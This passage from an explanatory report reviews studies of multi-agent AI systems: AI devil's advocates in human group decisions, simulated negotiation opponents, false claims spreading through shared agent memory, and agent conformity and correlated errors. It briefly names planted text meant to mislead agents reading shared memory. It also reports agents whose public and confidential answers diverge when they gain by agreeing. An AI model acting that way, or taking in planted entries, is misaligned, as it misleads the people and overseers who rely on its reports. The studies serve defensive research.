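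A devil's advocate should help most when everyone in a group leans the same wrong way. GPT-4o was not told to challenge the favourite in the city experiment, and the lack of an opposing argument may be why the extra facts made no difference. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and better-timed messages, and their shared facilitator knew which subjects each member could speak about.

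The measure of success may also explain part of the gap. If facilitation mostly turns split votes into unanimous ones, as the hiring results suggest, the city experiment would have missed much of the effect by counting majority decisions. The most useful next experiment would give everyone in a hiring group facts that favour the same wrong candidate and vary only whether the facilitator argues against that candidate. Córdova and colleagues propose aligning members' initial preferences to make the task harder.

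### Challenging an AI's advice or the majority

Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of a devil's advocate without summaries or nudges. They had 350 people, in 120 groups of two or three, predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction and then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case, and the majority's final prediction counted. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the experiment's pool of cases, it was right 37.5% of the time about those defendants and 62.5% of the time about the others.

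The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. In some groups it challenged RiskComp's prediction, and in others it challenged the view that most members held at the start. It either posted three short criticisms at the beginning or took part throughout. When taking part throughout, it checked each new message and replied only if the message contained reasoning about the case and the writer agreed with the view the devil's advocate had to oppose.

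Of the four versions, only the one that took part throughout and challenged RiskComp significantly improved the groups' accuracy. The evidence for this is thin because the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and with four versions compared with the control groups, one such result could easily be luck. Most of the improvement came from cases like those in RiskComp's training data. For defendants unlike those in the training data, where RiskComp's advice was worst, the devil's advocate did not reliably stop groups from following wrong predictions.

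Challenging the majority made no significant difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model could not argue as convincingly as a sincere dissenter, or that its objections discouraged people from talking. A devil's advocate with a fixed target also objects when the target is right, so, like a critic of an agent's draft, it can turn right answers into wrong ones. Even RiskComp was right in just over half of the cases in the pool, so an advocate that always opposed it would argue for the wrong prediction more often than not.

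The groups that became more accurate rated their own performance lowest of all the groups. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful than the control groups did (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). They felt worse with an adversary that may have helped them, while people in the charity experiment liked a facilitator that had no measurable benefit for agreement. To find out whether a devil's advocate is working, a team should therefore look at its decisions as well as asking members what they think. For example, it could record each member's choice before and after the objection and later check which was right.

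### When one member has less power

Some people stay silent because they could be penalised for objecting. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, recreated this situation with 12 groups of four people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior deserved extra pay, although everyone eventually received the same amount. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bolder one.

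Each group completed one task without AI and one with a devil's advocate running on GPT-4o. About every eight messages, the AI acknowledged the majority's view and asked a question that pointed to an alternative. Average satisfaction with the discussion rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Both changes were significant for juniors and seniors alike. How safe juniors felt expressing disagreement (their psychological safety) rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but with only 12 juniors, that could easily be chance. One junior liked that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion."

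A larger experiment added a way for the junior to object anonymously. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 96 people in 24 groups. Every group did one task without AI and the other with the same kind of devil's advocate as before. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own, mixed in with arguments it had generated itself. The seniors did not know about this private channel.

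| Juniors' average rating (out of 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | Not compared here | 5.08 | 3.25 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but on average they felt less safe and more marginalised with it. The drop in how safe they felt was statistically significant after allowing for differences between individuals. Seniors' ratings barely changed.

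Interviews suggest why. Some juniors expected their opinion to carry more weight if it came from the AI, but the seniors dismissed it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The group did not know the view was a junior's, so the junior had to keep quiet instead of defending it or answering questions about it. The relay was also slow, because it posted only once every eight turns, and tiring, because the junior had to follow the discussion while deciding what to send. One participant complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

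The juniors' average safety score with counterarguments and its standard deviation are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the larger experiment probably includes the groups from the smaller one. The two experiments should not count as independent confirmation. If the groups are the same, the apparent fall from 4.25 to 4.08 is misleading, because the juniors who received only counterarguments would have started at 3.67 and risen slightly, while those with the relay would have started at about 4.8 and fallen to 3.17. Each half had only 12 juniors, all playing an assigned role among strangers.

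Neither kind of AI clearly gave juniors more influence over the result. In the larger experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether a different choice would have been better. The case for AI counterarguments in these groups is that people were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, and some juniors felt less alone.

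The relay also shows that sincerity does little for an argument if listeners can't see it. The juniors meant what they wrote, but the seniors thought it came from an AI that was there to disagree. Suppose Ines at the river charity thinks the sampling schedule is impossible, and Ruth, who will sign the application, is committed to it. An AI that openly questions the schedule may make it easier for Ines to speak. If the AI instead posts her objection as its own, Ruth may dismiss the only warning from someone who has done the fieldwork.

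## What can simulated opponents add?

A simulated opponent is an agent that plays a party with its own aims, such as a supplier, a rival or opposing counsel. A critic should stop objecting once a draft is right, but an opponent may turn down a fair offer because it wants a better one. A devil's advocate in a meeting also argues against people, but has nothing to gain from the outcome. A simulated opponent works well if it behaves as the real party might, which is harder to check than whether a critic's objection is correct.

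### Rehearsing a contract

Suppose the river charity wins its grant and needs a laboratory to test 400 water samples a year. The budget is £18,000, or £45 a sample, and the laboratory's list price is £52. Ruth and Tomasz will negotiate. Ines, who has dealt with laboratories before, writes a brief for an agent that will play the laboratory. Ruth and Tomasz do not read it.

| Part of the set-up | For the laboratory agent |
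|---|---|
| Aims, most important first | Keep the price close to £52; win a two-year contract; avoid promising results in under ten days |
| Red lines | Nothing below £43 a sample; no penalties for late results |
| Information it may not see | The charity's budget, notes and private messages |
| Rules | Each turn, make an offer, accept, refuse or walk away, with a short reason; give the other side no advice |
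| Stopping point | Both sides accept the same terms, one side leaves, or ten turns pass |

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) simulated negotiations over regulations with a similar design. Each agent had ranked aims and red lines, saw the last five public turns, and chose one of five moves. The charity's harness should also keep the laboratory agent out of the shared folder, because an agent that has read the budget may use the figure even if told to ignore it.

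Ruth opens at £40 a sample. The agent refuses and offers £50. Tomasz then mentions that the charity has only £18,000 for the year, so the agent divides by 400, offers £45 and stays there. When Ruth proposes a two-year contract, it accepts £44.

In the debrief, the team should separate what it learned about itself from what the agent made up. Tomasz revealed the most the charity could pay, and he could make the same mistake with the real laboratory. The discount for a longer contract, however, came from Ines's guess about what laboratories want, so the charity can ask the laboratory about it but has no evidence of what the answer will be. Ines can make this easier by marking each line of her brief as a guess or as something from a document. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in a tool for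 practising interviews on simulated people. Researchers can trace each theme back to the replies behind it, although those replies are still simulated.

### One brief, very different opponents

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models write constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions included the "Hegemon", an authoritarian character with access to three texts on authoritarian constitutions. The debaters wrote proposals separately, reacted to the pooled proposals and made final arguments. The secretary then drafted the constitution, and the debaters voted on every clause.

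The Hegemon voted against 25.4% of clauses overall, but its behaviour depended heavily on the model. It opposed 93.9% with GLM-4.5-Air, although in only two sessions, and none with Mistral Small 3.2 or Elephant Alpha. The libertarian also varied, opposing 37.2% of clauses with Gemini 2.5 Flash and none with Elephant Alpha.

The first proposals from the Mistral and Elephant Hegemons, written before they had seen anyone else's, were already indistinguishable from those of the cooperative characters. These agents never took on their role, whereas persona drift usually means that a character loses its role during a long conversation. Reminding such an agent of its role halfway through would come too late, so a team should test its opponent before the rehearsal begins.

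The debate changed the final text modestly. Only about half of the clauses closely resembled an opening proposal. Ricaud and Galushko had two other models draft each constitution twice, once from the opening proposals alone and once from the debate, to isolate the effect of debate. Drafting from the debate raised the share of clauses about non-discrimination from 4.2% to 6.9% and lowered the share about transparency from 14.3% to 11.5%. These shifts were larger than chance would explain, but the clauses were no more novel than those drafted from the proposals alone.

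The Hegemon had no detectable effect on the text, even with models that played it well. Ricaud and Galushko point out that one dissenter cannot defeat a clause under majority rule. Voting also took place after the secretary had finished the text they analysed, so the Hegemon could influence the draft only through its proposals and arguments. The laboratory agent has more power over the charity, since there is no contract unless it agrees.

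The speaking order may have mattered more than the Hegemon did. The digital rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses with an identifiable source, while most other characters supplied about 15% each. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the expert always going first, because its file came first alphabetically. The expert was also the only regular debater with reference documents, which may have helped.

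### Simulated objections from the public

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested an agent somewhere between an opponent and a critic, which represented people with their own interests but didn't bargain. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, each student spent about 15 minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities and then revised the design. One group reflected without help, another worked through a written guide to conflicts between stakeholders, adapted from the agent's instructions, and the third used the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1.

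The agent posted four objections, each from the viewpoint of a specific group of people. Its instructions were to be confrontational and suggest no fixes. The student could label each objection as useful or not, and mark which parts of the design to leave alone or challenge further. The agent then posted four more objections.

| Average per student | Reflection | Written guide | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
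| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (out of 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Both the guide and the agent led to significantly more editing and reconsideration than reflection did. The agent did not produce significantly more editing than the guide, so much of the benefit may come from thinking about conflicts at all. Only the agent group reported a significantly greater change in thinking than the reflection group. Students who used the guide added significantly fewer ideas than the reflection group, and the guide seems to have discouraged some of them. One said that questions about whether stakeholders would approve "brought all those ideas down".

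The agent's objections gave students something specific to answer. One student had proposed a chatbot to resolve every question online. After the agent objected that older people might not use a computer or smartphone, the student revised the chatbot to pass people on to the city's call centre, which looks like an improvement. The experiment shows that students revised more, but it doesn't establish that their designs got better, because Han and Martelaro counted changes and asked students for their opinions, and nobody independently rated the finished designs.

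Students used about half of their 125 labels to mark objections they found useful. One thought some objections were stereotyped, but added that "there will definitely be people like this." That is true of almost any stereotype, and a designer still wouldn't know how many residents share the concern or how much it matters to them. Several students felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas. Han and Martelaro warn against this, since an agent's objections cannot replace talking to residents. Students could also steer the agent away from awkward subjects. Eleven of the 15 marked existing ideas as off limits, and some of these were plans to use AI or a chatbot.

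### Negotiation practice and moot courts

The evidence is mixed on whether a rehearsal partner helps people more than a good book. Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, randomly assigned 267 people to prepare to ask their boss for a raise, a promotion or time off, using a specialised AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT or a handbook. The coach asked about the boss's personality, gave advice and then played the boss.

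| Average result | Coach with simulated boss | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Change in willingness to start | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Change in sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Ease of use (out of 100) | 74.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |

The handbook did significantly better than the coach on empowerment and ease of use. Fear fell most with the coach, but hardly more than with the handbook. Duddu and colleagues report a significant difference in fear between the coach and ChatGPT, but their test statistic (t = −1.8) falls a little short of the usual two-sided threshold. In separate interviews, people valued the chance to rehearse but found the AI's advice wordy and fragmented. A team could therefore read a handbook first and use the agent only for practice. The experiment measured how people felt immediately afterwards,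 so it can't show whether any of the three methods would help them get a raise.

Lawyers rehearse for appeal hearings in moot courts, where people playing judges interrupt with difficult questions. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play individual US Supreme Court justices and compared their questions with transcripts of 62 real cases. People comparing pairs of questions often found the simulated ones more realistic. The best simulator had a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 41.1% for the real justices, partly because real justices also make routine procedural remarks. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues from the real hearings, so they are a reasonable way to look for gaps in an argument.

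The simulated justices asked a narrower range of questions than real ones and often failed to challenge extraordinary behaviour. In one test, when the advocate abandoned the client's case and argued for the other side, the models challenged this less than 10% of the time. They did no better when an advocate made political remarks that a justice would be expected to dispute, and they objected to breaches of courtroom manners less than 40% of the time. Yet their questions were generally more combative than the real justices', so a simulated opponent can sound harsh while challenging too little. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, and newer ones may challenge advocates more.

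There is less evidence on whether practice improves later performance. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors, who practised on simulated patients with or without AI feedback. Because every group practised on simulated patients, the design can isolate the effect of the feedback but not of the practice. According to *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), few studies have tried such role-play in real classrooms.

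### Policy games

In a policy game, each player or group makes decisions for a country or organisation during a crisis. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students in four such games. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would match roughly 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models were therefore poor predictors of the students' choices.

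The set-up may explain some of that decline. The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, but under the published prompt the model returns both rounds in one reply. A single model also decides for every country, with all the country profiles in one context. This may be adequate for sketching a scenario, but a model that knows every country's position is not much use as an opponent.

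The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, and rarely reasoned like adversaries. But *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models also failed to respond realistically to differences between opponents. Telling every simulated opponent to be tougher could therefore make some less realistic.

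### Plausible conversations, implausible endings

In Andric's simulations, five agents had 15 turns to negotiate a regulation before an authority decided anything they had not resolved. Without structured notes of their own, the agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. When the models could reason before each move, some conversations looked much more realistic but ended the same way. In one scenario, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 became more conciliatory in 93% of runs and each negotiation took a different course, but all 15 runs ended without agreement.

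Simple scripted negotiators that conceded more as time ran out reached a deal in 14 of 15 runs, so agreement was possible under these rules. When the language-model agents kept private notes on concessions and open issues, they agreed in 141 of 180 runs, almost always by compromise. Real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time, so neither version gives a believable range of outcomes.

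Ines can catch some of these problems before Ruth and Tomasz start. She could offer the laboratory agent £10 a sample, which it should refuse, and then the full list price with every other term the laboratory wants, which it should accept. She could also argue the laboratory's case against the charity and see whether the agent notices. Running the same brief on a second model would show whether the agent's reluctance to concede comes from the brief or the model.

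Passing these tests would make the agent a better practice partner, but the charity still could not use it to predict the laboratory's decision. If 14 of 20 rehearsals ended in a deal at £44, that would not mean the charity had a 70% chance of getting that price. Giving the agent a page for notes might change the count completely without changing the real laboratory's position.

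## How do errors spread through shared memory and messages?

Shared memory lets one agent use what another has found. If the finding is wrong, other agents can repeat the mistake without opening the document that would have corrected it.

One of Ines's field reports at the river charity records that she has asked the landowner at Mill Farm for permission to take samples. The retrieval agent misreads the report, and the mistake spreads in three steps:

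1. The retrieval agent writes "Landowner at Mill Farm has agreed to sampling" in the shared notes, without naming the field report.
2. The drafting agent searches the notes for permissions, finds this line and writes in the work plan that the charity will sample at Mill Farm "with the landowner's agreement".
3. A third agent, which is listing the project's risks for Ruth, finds both the note and the work plan. It reports that two documents confirm the permission.

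Ruth now mistakes one misreading for two pieces of evidence, although the second and third agents used the text in their contexts reasonably. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three conditions that produce such cascades, all present here: agents treat one another's output as fact, repetition makes a claim more convincing, and the memory keeps unchecked claims for reuse.

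### Five kinds of bad entry

| Entry | Example at the charity | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| False | The landowner has agreed, when Ines has only asked | The original field report |
| Stale | The overheads limit is 15%, which was true until the foundation cut it | The date, and any later document |
| Missing | An agent learns that the laboratory closes in August but never records it | What each agent knows that the others don't |
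| Leaked | A note about Tomasz's salary turns up in an answer to a partner organisation | Who may read the note |
| Planted | An outsider puts misleading text in a document to influence the agents that read it | Where the claim came from, and who could have changed it |

Stale entries are easy to miss because search software usually picks notes by how well they match a question. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) points out that a note can still match closely after the team has changed its mind.

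The same kind of search can also leak information between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a search of everyone's pooled notes returned one user's entries to another. Keeping separate stores, filtering by owner and checking ownership after the search each prevented this. A shared agent must also forget what people ask it to delete. *GateMem* (2026) tested usefulness, access control and forgetting together in 91 long episodes and found a consistent tension among the three.

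### What agents do with a false memory

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how false claims enter a shared store and reach the answers drawn from it. Six agents read fictional documents over six rounds and proposed claims, and a rule determined which claims entered the store. A separate agent then answered a question using only the store. The experiment used three small open models and Claude Opus 5.

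When the store held one false claim and no true claim to contradict it, the answering agent asserted the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. This shows the risk of letting an agent rely on notes alone. It is not quite a measure of gullibility, because the agent had no other source to check and declined to answer whenever the store was empty.

A competing true claim helped a good deal. When one was present, agents gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and mentioned both answers in another 29%. When there were three or more false claims beside the true one, they gave only the false answer 42% of the time. If Ines finds the mistake about Mill Farm, she should therefore add a correction and remove the copies.

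Li and colleagues also stopped the agents from reading the store, so they could not repeat one another's claims. Agents running on Claude then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims written fell only from 28 to 27 over 60 runs. The false claims came mostly from the documents, and repetition made them look better supported. The store accepted every claim in this comparison. Repetition might do more harm if the store accepted claims based on how many supporters they had, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

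### Spread through messages

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted a single false claim into groups of agents and tracked who adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output stated it or depended on it. Their model has two main quantities. The first, β, is the chance that one sender who holds the claim passes it to a recipient in a given round. The second, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim. If m senders hold the claim, a recipient adopts it in the next round with probability

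1 − (1 − β)ᵐ.

In groups where all the agents could message one another, the best fit was β = 0.37. At that value, the formula gives one sender a 37% chance of persuading a recipient, two senders a 60% chance and three senders a 75% chance. It counts each sender as a separate chance to persuade, even one that only copied another. Agents may behave this way, but it would be a poor way to weigh evidence.

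Agents hardly ever dropped the claim (the fitted values of δ were at most 0.025). By the end, 82% to 100% of them held it, depending on how the group was connected.

In the model, a claim held by few agents spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius of the communication network) measures how strongly messages circulate. If six agents all read one another, ρ = 5 and βρ = 1.85, far above δ = 0.025. In a one-way chain ρ is zero, yet a false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last. The condition is therefore less suited to pipelines than to groups whose members discuss their work.

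Agents can also correct one another's errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which studies chains of agents, notes that later agents may preserve or amplify an early false claim, but may also soften or correct it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false information to some members of three- and five-agent debates. According to Li and colleagues, it found that majorities can correct misinformed agents.

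Whether a later agent catches an error probably depends on the kind of claim. An agent can often recognise a mistake about chemistry or history from its training, but training data won't include local facts such as whether the owner of Mill Farm has agreed to anything, so somebody has to check those against the source.

### Stale reports and identical reactions

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested what agents do with an old report. Sixteen agents each had a job to send to one of two servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds old and still listed the server's capacity as zero.

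In one controlled test, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had seen no requests succeed at server A. With only the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, none of them tried A in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A could recover. With a compact report, 1.4% of the Haiku agents tried A. With a longer report that dated each server's entry and marked it as delayed, 99.3% did. In a follow-up, adding only the separate dates produced most of this increase. An agent seems to need both a date and a reason to think the fact may have changed. The charity's note could read "15%, from the original call; the foundation may revise this on its questions page".

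Accurate information then caused a different problem, because copies of a model that read the same note tend to do the same thing, even when the group needs them to act differently. When nine Haiku agents learned that a request to server A had succeeded, all nine chose A, which could process only six jobs, while server B stood idle and could have processed two more. With two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents spread out their requests and completed more jobs when each received a different number, with no instructions about using it.

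### When to believe another agent

Anthropic's August 2026 study shows why simply telling agents to trust one another more, or less, is a poor remedy. In the hidden-profile test described earlier, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so less than half the time. The facts that all the agents had favoured the wrong option, and individual agents held the decisive facts. A group could fail because an agent didn't share a decisive fact, or because the others heard it but stayed with the consensus.

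Anthropic also tested whether an agent could notice a liar. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

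An agent that disagreed with the consensus could be right in the hidden-profile groups, but among the scouts, the source that disagreed with the others was lying. Telling agents to take every colleague's report seriously would therefore help a group use a decisive private fact, but it would also make the listener believe the liar. If agents were told instead to discount reports that conflict with the majority, the listener would be protected, but the group would ignore the agent with the decisive fact.

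This trade-off applies when an agent is equally trusting in both situations. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can get better at telling them apart. Agents can also ask for evidence instead of relying on how many others agree. If only one agent reports that the landowner has refused, another can ask to see the letter. Anthropic points out that people also rely on reputations and courts, which have no equivalent yet for agents.

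### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

Conformity means changing an answer towards what others in a group have said. It is easy to overestimate because models often change their answers even without seeing anyone else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On questions where the agents disagreed, each agent then answered again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

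Agents changed 37% of these answers when they reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29.3% of the cases where the agent kept its answer when alone. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only after it also read the reasoning, which is the closest of the three kinds of change to persuasion.

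| What the agent needed to change its answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Yielding to bare answers corrected slightly more errors than it caused, while changes that required reasoning caused slightly more errors than they corrected. Unsound arguments can also persuade models. In a separate test on cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, it adopted a wrong answer 65% of the time when a peer only asserted it, and 78% when the peer added generic text that didn't help solve the problem. The same text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the wrong answer.

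A lone correct agent had little influence. When Hao and colleagues controlled the answers of four peers, accuracy was 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. Relying on agreement among peers helps when most agents are right, but it is dangerous when only one agent has the correct source.

How often a model adopts its peers' wrong answer also depends on which group the peers belong to. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers, across nine tasks. On average, models gave up their own judgement and adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" had an effect. Adding one correct peer from another group made models more likely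 to follow a wrong majority from their own, raising the rate to 21.4%.

Asking models to reason first halved their conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of group labels. These rates are not comparable with Hao and colleagues' 29.3%, which includes switches to correct answers and excludes agents that changed their answers on their own.

An agent may also agree in public and give a different answer in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) asked agents for both a public reply and a confidential one that no other agent would see. One scenario concerned whether to submit a scientific paper. When a relationship gave the targeted agent something to gain by agreeing, its two answers differed about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% otherwise. The rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for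 Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confidential reply may not be what the model believes, but the difference is a good reason not to treat agreement in a group chat as independent support.

### Why several copies give little confirmation

Agents can make the same error without influencing one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes false consensus caused by conformity from false consensus caused by a shared model, training or prompt. Having agents answer independently before they see one another's answers prevents only the first kind.

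Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, the rate at which both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both. If they were copies that always made the same errors, 10% would get past both, and the second copy would catch nothing the first had missed. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 4.2% would get past both.

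Choosing models from different families does little to reduce shared errors. In tests of 15 open models, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity. In the example above, that would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates would reduce them to 2.0%, even if the correlation stayed the same. In the actual tests, mixing families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

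Errors are also correlated in larger panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The effective number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation of their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

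The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The models are no longer new. People also disagree about many of the sentences, so some of the shared errors may be matters of judgement.

How strongly models' errors correlate depends on the task. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studied share-trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in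 Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. A drafting agent and a critic that are copies of one model are therefore likely to miss some of the same errors.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to catch some errors that two models share, without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the overheads limit is above 12%" and "the overheads limit is 12% or less". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test does not detect the error.

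### Source labels and tests for new entries

Li and colleagues compared eight rules for admitting claims to shared memory. The table shows five of them, with agents running on Claude Opus 5.

| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of cited sources | 67% | 53% |
| A model judges each claim | 47% | 44% |
| Two independent sources | 25% | 11% |
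| Recent, authoritative source and no contradiction | 12% | 35% |

Only the rule based on authoritative sources admitted true claims at a clearly higher rate than false ones. Requiring two independent sources kept out many false claims but an even larger share of true ones. That would be a serious loss for the charity, because Ines's report may be the only evidence.

The source rule's protection depends on accurate labels. Under the rule, agents never repeated a false claim when the reworded copy that came with it was labelled as a web page, but they repeated it 70% of the time when the copy was labelled as an official register. Source labels should therefore come from software that records which document an agent opened, not from the agent's own description.

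Removing duplicates was not enough either. Software that compared wording caught exact copies but usually missed paraphrases. Li and colleagues also tried an ideal version with a perfect record of which sources had copied which. It rejected every copy, but independent sources can both be wrong, and among claims with independent support it admitted 95% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

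Labels can also record how one note led to another. *MAP-Graph* (2026) links each memory to the records behind it, which makes it possible to trace the work plan's claim about Mill Farm back to the misread report. Xie and colleagues tested a layer that tracks where claims in messages came from and intervenes when one starts to spread. It prevented the false claim from taking over in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents could communicate.

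### Expiry, permissions and independent answers

Ezaki and colleagues' results support putting dates on entries, but they did not test automatic deletion. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that marks an old entry as inactive when a newer one contradicts it. This method suits the overheads limit better than a fixed expiry date, because nobody knows in advance when the foundation will change its rules. But if the newer entry is wrong, the service will mark a correct one as inactive.

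Write permissions limit who can introduce an error. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) lets owners and stewards edit a workspace, while viewers can read it and work on their own copies. The charity could let agents propose marking a permission as confirmed but allow only Ines to record the confirmation. The evidence for this remedy is thinner than for source labels, because Li and colleagues tested rules for which claims should enter memory, not for who may write them. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that access control does not determine which memories should be shared. Two authorised agents may also write at the same time, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists as a main challenge.

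Hao and colleagues tested independent first answers fairly directly. One GPT-4o agent scored 75.1%, and a vote among five agents that had not seen one another's answers scored 76.2%. When the agents disagreed and each reconsidered alone, the vote rose to 77.4%. Exchanging full reasoning produced the same score but used 57% more tokens. Voting on separate answers accounted for about half of the total gain over a single agent, at five times the tokens, and reconsidering alone accounted for the rest. However, the questions did not depend on facts that only one agent had. A group that divides its reading still has to exchange what it found, so each agent should record its facts and sources before it sees anyone else's conclusion.

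Telling agents to resist their peers is less promising. Hao and colleagues gave agents this instruction when they seemed most likely to conform. It reduced harmful changes by 1.4 percentage points and useful ones by 2.1, and produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

### Access rules in Collaborative Memory

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed rules for who can read what. Each user has private memory, and a shared memory holds entries that others may use. Every entry permanently records its time, the user and agents who contributed to it, and the resources they consulted. An agent can read an entry for a user only if two conditions hold at that moment:

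- The user has access to every agent that contributed to the entry.
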